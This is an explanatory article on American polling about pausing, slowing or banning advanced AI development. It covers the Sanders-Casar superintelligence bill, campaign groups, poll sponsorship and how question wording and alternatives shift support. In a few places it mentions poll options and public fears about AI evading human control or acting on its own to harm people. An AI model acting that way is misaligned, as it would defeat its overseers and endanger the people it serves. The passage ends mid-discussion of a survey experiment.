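# Public support for pausing AI development, and whether it is cheap to express

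## What does it mean to support an AI pause, and what could make that support cheap?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to the development of AI systems more powerful than today's, usually until companies or governments meet a stated safety condition. In the United States, many more people say they want a pause than demonstrate for one. The polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 and found that 68% backed a bill to pause advanced AI, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Six weeks later, about two dozen people gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco office as part of a nationwide walkout for a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

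The comparison is rough because the poll covered the whole country, while the office was one site on a day when activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses. Nobody would expect two-thirds of the electorate to attend a protest on a Tuesday. Still, the gap is wide enough to need explaining, and one possibility is that people give up almost nothing by saying yes to a pause. Whether that is right depends on what exactly they are endorsing and what kind of sacrifice is meant.

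### Pause, slowdown and ban

A pause stops work on the most capable AI systems and lets it resume later. A slowdown lets the work continue at a lower speed. A ban prohibits a kind of system with no set end date. Most current proposals for a ban apply to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. A person can support one of these policies and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks schools and employers need time to adjust may want a slowdown but see no use in a ban, while someone who fears only that superintelligence would escape human control may want a ban but be content for less capable AI to be developed at full speed.

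In public argument, people blur the distinctions between slowing, pausing and banning AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sponsored the September bill, said in an interview for Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story, that it "doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" Yet in a written statement quoted in Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), he rejected a mere slowdown: "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." Will Petillo, who welcomes new volunteers at the campaign group PauseAI, similarly told Haimes (2025), the host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the group's main demand is "trying to slow down the frontier" of AI development, meaning the largest models from the best-known companies. The Data for Progress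 question combined a temporary pause and a permanent ban in one proposal, so the 68% includes an unknown number of voters who wanted only one of the two.

### From a six-month letter to a bill in Congress

The demand reached a wide audience in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, and none of the leading laboratories stopped.

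Critics of the letter asked what anyone could achieve in six months. PauseAI, which formed after the letter to keep pressing its demand, dropped the time limit and asks for a pause of "as long as it needs to be", as Petillo told Haimes. Petillo also argued that even a five-minute pause, useless in itself, would be worth having if governments had really enforced and monitored it, because they would first have had to start talking to each other, work out how to check compliance and get the parties to agree. On this view, the value of a pause lies largely in what has to happen before it starts. The argument applies much better to a pause by international agreement than to one that a single legislature imposes on its own companies.

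In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The 2023 letter would have interrupted work on the next models, while the 2025 statement leaves open how close to superintelligence a company may come. The statement also replaces a period of months with two conditions that might never be met, which puts it somewhere between a long pause and a ban.

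In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the building of AI data centres until Congress had passed an AI safety law. Sanders's office published the text, which cites the heads of AI companies in support. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would back a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

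On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban on superintelligence before. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. Its two main parts differ in scope and duration.

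The temporary part would halt development of "advanced" AI, which the official summary described by Stan defines as systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations). The halt would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It therefore has no fixed end date, and ending it depends on Congress creating and funding a department that does not exist. Companies could then resume, but they would need a charter to build or sell advanced systems, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar stressed the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

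The permanent part would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, but the definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary accompanying the announcement, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill text, as Stan describes it, requires a system to beat human performance in most domains, rather than just match it. Both versions also count any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs elsewhere. Data for Progress released its poll on 9 September, before the bill text was out, so its respondents were judging a description of the bill.

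The bill's penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty for companies. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

The bill is unlikely to pass. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Congress under Republican control, and President Trump opposes restrictions of this kind. Even some who share the sponsors' fears did not fully support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". By early December 2026 the press had reported no hearing or vote. Unless both chambers pass the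 bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse.

### The groups

PauseAI, an international volunteer organisation, wants governments to halt the largest training runs for as long as safety requires. Stop AI, which began in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience such as blocking office doors. Stop the AI Race holds rallies in San Francisco, including one outside the Dreamforce technology conference (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). One of its organisers spoke at the October walkout. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind that walkout, launched in August 2026 and wants federal legislation. Its founders are climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. In Britain, Pull the Plug UK marched on Downing Street in December with the climate movement Extinction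 Rebellion, calling for urgent regulation and an end to data centre expansion (Mills 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

These demands overlap but are not the same. One sign outside OpenAI's office in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the person carrying it may not have cared about superintelligence. A head count at a rally is therefore about as imprecise a measure of support for a pause as a poll question that combines a pause with a ban.

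### Three costs, and three meanings of "cheap"

Suppose a town council proposes to close a residential street to through traffic. One resident takes a few seconds to tell a neighbour that it sounds like a good idea. Another spends most of a week's free time going to three evening meetings and collecting signatures door to door. If the council closes the street, both residents have to drive the long way round every morning, unless one of them has no car and so gives up nothing.

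With AI, too, the cost of expression is what people lose by saying they support a pause. It is close to zero for someone answering a poll, but higher for people inside the industry, whose employers might mind. Cappelletti reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both put their names to statements backing the Sanders-Casar bill.

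The cost of action is what people lose by working for a pause, and it varies widely. Writing a letter is at the low end. Petillo told Haimes that when one of PauseAI's lobbyists asked policymakers what it would take for them to lead on the issue, one answer was ten letters from constituents within a week. Giving up a job is a much greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams. A hunger strike goes further still. Elliot Callender, aged 22, had gone ten days without food outside Anthropic's headquarters when Pho (2026) described the protest in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. Pho also remarked that few of those who warn of an AI apocalypse are open to drastic measures, so the gap between what people say and what they do exists inside the movement as well as outside it.

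People would also lose something from the pause itself if it took effect. Petillo conceded to Haimes that slowing AI also means "slowing down, you know, good societal effects". Some people would get a medicine later or lose a job. The country as a whole would also lose if, as opponents of restrictions argue, China kept developing AI while the United States paused.

"Support for a pause is cheap" can therefore be any of three claims, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

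Calling support for a pause "cheap" may mean that people give up nothing by expressing it. A yes is then little evidence of how strongly someone feels, because both a person who has long worried about AI and a person who first thought about it when asked can say yes. The answer can still be sincere, just as people can tell pollsters their true age without giving anything up.

Calling support for a pause "cheap" may mean that supporters would not give up time or money, or change their votes, to bring one about. Whether they do these things is an imperfect test of conviction, because a convinced supporter may skip a protest, reasonably thinking that one more marcher would change nothing.

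Calling support cheap may also mean that supporters would lose little from a pause, or that they think so. If they have overlooked a real loss, their support should fall once a pollster mentions it, and fall further once a law imposes it. If they really would lose little, like the resident without a car, their support can be both cheap and durable.

Conditional promises are also easy to make. A chief executive who would pause if every rival and every country did so gives up nothing until that happens, and can be fairly sure that it will not happen soon. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders made a similar complaint about the companies' written safety policies. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, but the office said none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words".

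Economists distinguish between what people say they want and what their choices show they want. Stated support for a pause is what people express in a poll or by signing a statement, while revealed support is what they show by giving up money, time or convenience for it, or by basing their vote on it. Revealed support is harder to fake, but it can also mislead. For example, using a chatbot every day does not show that someone opposes a pause, because halting the development of more powerful systems would leave today's chatbots available.

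### How a poll is made

Most of the evidence on stated support comes from polls. A pollster questions a sample, a small group meant to represent a larger population such as likely voters. In the textbook method, the sample is chosen at random, so everyone in the population is equally likely to be in it. Many pollsters now use an opt-in panel instead, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys, usually for a small reward. Panel members therefore gain slightly by stating a view and give up almost nothing. Because the people who answer never match the population exactly, the pollster then weights the replies. If women make up 52% of voters but 40% of the sample, each woman's answer counts as 1.3 answers and each man's as 0.8. The margin of error measures how far a result might be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of n people, a share p of whom give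 some answer, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,300 people, that is at most 2.7 percentage points either way. Weighting widens it somewhat. The formula is only an approximation for an opt-in panel, because the members were not chosen at random and may differ from other people in ways that weighting by age, sex and education does not correct. The margin of error also doesn't account for the effect of a question's wording.

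## How many people say they support a pause?

Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI is developing too fast, whether companies should slow it down, whether they should pause it, and whether the law should ban its most powerful forms. When pollsters ask about one proposal at a time, support drops surprisingly little as the proposals get stronger, even though someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting to pause it. In almost every poll, between half and three-quarters of people agree.

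### Too fast

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Another 27% called the pace about right and 8% called it too slow, according to the Associated Press story that Fortune published as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, held the interviews from 24 to 28 September 2026, starting three weeks after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. NORC recruits its panel by random selection instead of letting people sign up, and the centre gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

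Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share from a February survey, in which 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Another 16% were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its sample. AP-NORC's share was eight points higher than Pew's for "about right" and six points higher for "too slow", but only one point higher for "too fast". The comparison is loose because the surveys were seven months apart and used different panels. Still, it suggests that people without a view tend not to pick "too fast" when they have to choose, and that guesses do not account for much of the majority.

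YouGov, an online polling company, asked about the pace of AI twice in the spring for *The Economist*. In the first poll, on 9–11 May, 71% said AI was moving too fast and 2% said too slowly. The second poll, from 29 May to 1 June, used a slightly different question and found that 22% were content with the pace and 1% wanted it faster (YouGov, 2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans again said "too quickly".

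In a Politico survey, only 44% said AI was developing too fast, far below the 70% that Sanders had cited from surveys by Semafor and Gallup, according to the technology news site Digital Today. About two-thirds of Politico's respondents wanted stronger regulation or broader guidelines. At least a fifth of respondents therefore wanted more rules without saying AI was moving too fast, so support for regulation shouldn't be read as support for a pause.

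### Slow down

In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with AI's advance. Both figures appear in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls that the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen compiled to argue for regulation. The list also includes an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 72% of voters preferred slowing down. YouGov conducted that survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

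Some of the highest figures measure support for careful development more than for slower development. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that they favoured careful development to manage AI's risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Public Citizen lists this as voters saying "go slow", but voters may think a company can be careful without being slow. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports on a poll in which 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower. Those respondents accepted a slowdown as a side effect, which is weaker support than asking for one.

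In a national poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, adults chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", which is effectively a pause. Together the two groups make up 77% of the public, but fewer than a third of people chose to stop when they could choose a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

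### Pause

The first polls on a pause followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2023. YouGov tried three versions of the question and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked its own version of 2,444 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To correct for differences between Prolific's users and the population, it estimated opinion for each combination of age, sex, race, income, education and party, then weighted each estimate by that group's share of the population. It estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

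Rethink Priorities attributed its lower figure to more neutral wording. In one version of its question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities wrote "some" and added that others disagreed. Mentioning disagreement can't explain the gap alone, because YouGov still found 60% in favour with another version that included a statement of opposition. The difference may come from the samples or the answer options.

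The same survey contains some of the best early evidence that support was mild. Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all, leaving 28% who worried a fair amount or more. Since 51% backed a pause, at least 23% of adults, nearly half of the supporters, must have backed it without worrying much. People who worried more or expected AI to do harm were more likely to support a pause, so the answers were not random. But Rethink Priorities warned that the topic was new to most people and that pollsters might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot.

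The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey from 29 September to 5 October 2025, shortly before it published the Statement on Superintelligence. The survey first gave 2,000 adults a short description of terms such as "superhuman AI" and asked about both benefits and risks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, while 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both. A person could coherently want a pause now and slow progress afterwards, but someone who agrees with whatever sounds cautious would give the same two answers. The totals don't show how many respondents were of each kind.

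Requiring proof of safety is even more popular when it applies only to products. In a 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 76% of 2,000 adults said companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", 12% said they should not, and 12% were unsure (Demand Progress, *AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). Under that rule, a company could keep training ever more powerful systems as long as it didn't release them.

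### Ban

Of the polls on a pause or ban that give a single yes-or-no result, the Data for Progress poll on the Sanders-Casar bill is the newest and shows the highest support. Among likely voters, 68% were in favour and 25% were opposed. According to Common Dreams, support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

Only 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that month that AI was developing too fast, yet 63% backed the bill to halt it. Among Democrats, 76% thought AI was developing too fast and slightly fewer, 72%, backed the bill. Chance could account for part of the nine-point difference among Republicans, because each poll included only several hundred people from each party. The bill poll also sampled likely voters, while AP-NORC sampled all adults. The two views are consistent, since someone may be happy with today's pace and still want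 to forbid a machine that nobody could control. But it may also be that a bill described in a sentence or two is easy to approve, even for people who have no complaint about the speed of AI.

Few polls separate a ban with no end date from one that would lift once AI was safe. The Future of Life Institute did so for "expert-level" AI, which would rival human experts. Of its respondents, 17% never wanted anyone to develop such AI, and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the institute reported one combined figure of 64% for these two answers. Support for an immediate pause, which was a separate question, was also 64%. Only 5% wanted either kind of AI as quickly as possible.

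In a survey reported just before the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Someone can oppose this without wanting to make it a crime, which the Sanders-Casar bill would do.

The table sets out the main results, from the weakest proposition to the strongest. All of them come from the United States.

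| What people judged | Pollster, and sponsor if different | Date and sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 24–28 Sept 2026; 2,140 adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Labow; Fortune |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov for *The Economist* | 29 May–1 June 2026; adults | Democrats 71%, independents 59%, Republicans 66% | YouGov |
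| AI is moving too fast | YouGov for *The Economist* | 9–11 May 2026; adults | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly | YouGov |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Pew Research Center | 17–23 Feb 2026; adults | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| AI is developing too fast | Politico | 2026 | 44% too fast | Digital Today |
| AI development needs to slow down | Ipsos | March 2026; adults | 66% agree | Public Citizen |
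| Slowing down AI development | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Aug 2023; voters | 72% prefer it | Public Citizen |
| "Slow, heavily regulated" development | Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025; 2,000 adults | 73% support | Future of Life Institute |
| What AI companies should do, from four options | Quinnipiac University | Published 30 Sept 2026; adults | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll |
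| An "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025; 2,000 adults | 64% support | Future of Life Institute |
| A pause on certain AI research | Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 adults | 51% support, 25% oppose | Rethink Priorities |
| The same, in three versions | YouGov | Spring 2023; adults | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose | Rethink Priorities |
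| A temporary pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress | Sept 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025; 2,000 adults | 64% agree | Future of Life Institute |
| Companies building superintelligence | Pollster for the Mousicos report | Reported 30 Oct 2026; voters | Over half oppose | Mousicos |

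### Is support growing?

The polls don't show a real trend in support, because the pollsters, samples and questions changed each time. Support for a pause was 51–61% in 2023, 64% in 2025 and 68% in 2026, while support for slowing down was 72% in 2023 and 66% in 2026.

Repeated questions are a better guide, although they ask about harm rather than a pause. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its survey with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In YouGov's polls, the share very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race fell from 46% in 2023, according to Rethink Priorities, to 37% in March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53%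 in September 2026, with little change since March 2026.

After the alarm of 2023, Americans seem to have become less negative about AI for a while, then more negative again. In Gallup's data, their views have only returned to where they started. If support for a pause mostly reflects a general feeling about AI, it probably dipped and recovered too, though none of these polls tested that.

The share of people who think AI is moving too fast did not clearly rise during 2026. It was 63% in February, 71% in May and 64% in late September, after Coxon's resignation and a month of warnings from inside the industry. The three figures come from different pollsters, whose differences in method could easily mask a modest rise but would be less likely to mask a surge.

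### Sex, age, party and country

Women are more likely than men to favour pausing or slowing AI development. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, opposition to a pause was about 1.5 times as common among men as among women, though supporters outnumbered opponents in both groups. Fox News found a similar gender difference in 2025, and mothers were also more likely than fathers to favour a slower pace.

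Polls conflict on whether older or younger people are more cautious about AI. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found the strongest support for a pause among the oldest people. In December 2025, Fox News found that voters under 30 were more likely to favour a slower pace, and voters aged 65 and over more likely to favour forging ahead. The AP story on the September 2026 poll also describes people under 30 as more concerned than those aged 60 or older. But in YouGov's poll of May and June 2026, 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace of AI, compared with 18% of older adults.

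Part of the explanation may be that young people changed their minds. Gallup found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. They were less negative than the public as a whole at the start and more negative at the end. This would reconcile the 2023 result with the later ones, except for YouGov's. But YouGov's younger group includes people up to age 44, and people in their thirties and early forties may be more at ease with AI than people in their twenties. Pew's figures do not suggest that young adults are enthusiastic about AI either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes views on AI's speed as tilting negative "even for younger adults".

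Party differences are small by American standards. Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause did not vary with political identity, although Democrats were more supportive of a federal regulator. It suggested that respondents might have been thinking of a pause that companies imposed on themselves. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center published its own survey, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 5 points in YouGov's late May poll on the pace of AI and 9 points in the Data for Progress poll on the bill.

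AP-NORC, however, found a gap of 22 points. That could be a quirk of one survey, or Republicans may be starting to follow President Trump, who has argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. A second AP-NORC poll would help to show which. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

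YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings about AI's dangers, shows that worry is rising outside the United States as well. But Rethink Priorities' figures show that many Americans back a pause while worrying little, so a British poll on worry does not measure British support for a pause. American majorities for a pause do not establish that majorities in other countries support one either, which matters to anyone who wants a pause by international agreement.

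### Who pays for the polls

Several of the most quoted results come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and the AI Policy Institute and Demand Progress campaign for tighter rules. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, was testing a bill by two progressive politicians. AP-NORC, Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and Quinnipiac do not campaign on AI. YouGov works for a range of clients, including *The Economist* and the AI Policy Institute.

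Polls on slowing down AI development gave similar results, with the AI Policy Institute finding 72% support and Ipsos 66%, in surveys more than two years apart. On a pause, the campaigners' figures of 64% and 68% are somewhat higher than the 58–61% that YouGov found in 2023, and well above the 51% that Rethink Priorities found. Rethink Priorities, which is not sceptical of AI risk, had tried to word its question so that it would not nudge people towards saying yes. It published the result on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take the danger of extinction seriously.

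A campaign group can get a favorable number without falsifying anything, by choosing which policy to ask about, explaining the risks first and publishing the results that suit it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's survey asked about a pause and slow development separately, so respondents could approve of both and the institute could report a majority for each. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute instead made voters choose among policies, and they picked mandatory safety standards whenever that was an option (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

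Quinnipiac's 30% is the independent result most comparable to the Future of Life Institute's 64%, since both polls describe stopping until AI is shown or judged to be safe. Sponsorship is unlikely to explain the 34-point gap, because sponsored and independent polls find very similar support for slowing down. Quinnipiac offered respondents a milder option, and nearly half chose it.

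## Does the answer change with the wording and the alternatives?

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey tested more directly than Quinnipiac's poll how much support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels a series of forced-choice questions, in which they picked between two policies instead of approving or rejecting one, or said they were unsure.

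The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal uses of AI, and its makers would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to take safety and security measures with their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. Under the option the institute labelled a "ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until further research proved such systems safe. That end condition makes the "ban" really a pause. The institute also asked a parallel set of questions about data centres in the voter's own community.

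| Choice | Stricter option | Looser option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Pause, or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails, or without AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

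### How the same voters can give all these answers

Voters preferred a pause to no regulation by 46 points, but they preferred guardrails to a pause by 45 points. In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

These results are consistent with each other if most voters rank guardrails first, a pause second and no regulation last. Suppose that anyone who prefers a pause to guardrails also prefers it to no regulation, and that anyone who prefers no regulation to guardrails also prefers it to a pause. Then 21% of voters want a pause most, 8% want no regulation most, and the other 71% prefer guardrails or are unsure. Without guardrails as an option, 42 of those 71 points go to the pause, 9 to no regulation and about 20 to "not sure". Two-thirds of the pause's 63% therefore comes from people who did not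 pick it over guardrails.

The AI Policy Institute reads the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That seems right, but if Congress could not agree on guardrails, these voters would still prefer a pause, their second choice, to no regulation.

A yes-or-no question about a pause leaves respondents to imagine the alternative. When Data for Progress asked about the Sanders-Casar bill, 68% said yes, close to the 63% who chose a pause over no regulation. This is consistent with many respondents taking "no" to mean leaving AI companies alone, but doesn't prove it, because the bill also included a permanent ban on superintelligence.

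The 82% who agreed with the statement could consistently prefer guardrails to a pause, because the statement covered only AI smarter than humans, while the pause covered anything more powerful than today's systems. A voter may want companies to keep improving AI until it approaches human ability and then prove they can control it. The guardrails option also required protection against AI evading human control, so some voters may have seen it as a way to enforce the statement they had just agreed with. Assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of voters agreed with the statement and chose guardrails over the pause.

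### Did the wording favour guardrails?

The three choices between a pause, guardrails and no regulation contain no objections, although the institute's report says its forced choices set each option "against its strongest objection". Voters did not read that guardrails might fail, that a pause might delay medicines, or that having no regulation might speed up progress.

The wording also favored guardrails. The institute described guardrails as a way to address two frightening dangers but mentioned no dangers when describing the pause. It also used the words "ban" and "illegal" for the pause, which sound harsher than "pause" and "guardrails". The institute did not test the same policy under the name "pause", so the true gap may be smaller than 45 points, though it would have to be much smaller to change the winner. Guardrails beat the pause by 64% to 26% among Democrats and by 69% to 18% among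 Republicans.

Other evidence suggests that the wording of a proposal usually affects support less than the alternative it is compared with. Support varied by at most 10 points across the versions of the pause question that YouGov and Rethink Priorities asked in 2023. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a pause was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails than when it was no regulation.

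Wording can still matter in unexpected ways. In the institute's survey, 59% supported having government experts test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and 71% supported a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release. More Republicans than Democrats supported the government tests (65% to 56%), but 72% of each party supported the bill. Some Democrats may have disliked giving the job to President Trump's administration. The two policies also differ in that only the bill would have made testing compulsory.

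### The data centre version

Support for keeping new data centres out of the community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. The local ban was worded identically both times, so the 19-point drop comes from the change in the alternative.

The drop was less than half as large as the one for the AI pause, perhaps because guardrails on AI don't address everything people dislike about a data centre. The institute listed safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers as possible guardrails, but didn't mention electricity bills, water or noise. Democrats split 44% to 44% between no data centres and data centres with guardrails.

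The forced choice between data centres with and without guardrails can mislead because voters who wanted no data centre could say so only by answering "not sure". 20% of voters gave that answer. The 73% who chose guardrails therefore include opponents who simply preferred a data centre with guardrails to one without. The claim in the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) that guardrails bring "majority support" holds only for this pair of options. When voters could refuse the data centre altogether, 47% accepted it with guardrails.

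### Slowing and stopping as separate answers

Most Americans in a September 2026 CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That fear is one of the main arguments for a halt, but the public still preferred a slowdown to a halt. Many people seem to think that a slower pace would give companies or governments enough time to deal with the danger.

An earlier study offered an even wider choice of answers. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts whether AI progress should pause, slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate. The experts had published at one of three leading machine learning conferences. Voters wanted slower progress than experts did, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (χ²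 = 56.04 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures how far the answers differ from what we would expect if both groups held the same views.

The comparison is better evidence about voters than about experts. The team emailed 8,000 researchers and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 1.5% agreed to take part, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI risk. Still, the study shows that voters' caution does not result only from pollsters leaving out the option to carry on as before.

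Middle options attract many people on other AI questions too. In Gallup (2026), 52% of respondents said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said it does more harm, and 9% said it does more good. Without the middle option, those who chose it would have had to pick a side or be recorded as undecided.

### The tendency to agree

People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, some to be polite and others to finish quickly. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and they commonly check for it by giving half the respondents the opposite statement. If 80% agree that companies should wait and 50% of a similar group agree that companies should go ahead, at least some respondents would have agreed with either statement.

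The AI Policy Institute did not run this check on its three agree-or-disagree statements. Agreeing with any of them meant favouring caution, and none came with a counterargument. One combined a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it, so anyone who accepted only half had no accurate answer. Agreement with the three statements ranged from 82% to 86%, while support for the survey's eight single proposals, which came with arguments from both sides, ranged from 55% to 71%. The proposals were also more specific, so the tendency to agree may explain only part of the gap.

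In other surveys, many people agreed with both sides of a question. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69.5% expected the use of AI in science to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least 21% expected both. In the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025), majorities considered the benefits of highly capable AI a good reason to develop it and the risks a good reason not to. People can reasonably hold both views, since a powerful technology can bring both benefits and harms. But people who see good reasons on both sides will readily agree with a statement that gives only one side's reasons.

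Almost everyone can agree with a vague enough statement. Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% said the government should write rules for AI companies, and 53% said companies should write a shared set. The 97% includes people who would be satisfied with an industry code as well as people who want AI development halted.

### Making people choose between packages

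Researchers can get around the tendency to agree with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages of policies instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. A person who likes one feature of a package may have to accept another they dislike. The features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each one changes people's choices.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran such an experiment on AI rules with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Before choosing, respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, in policing or in war.

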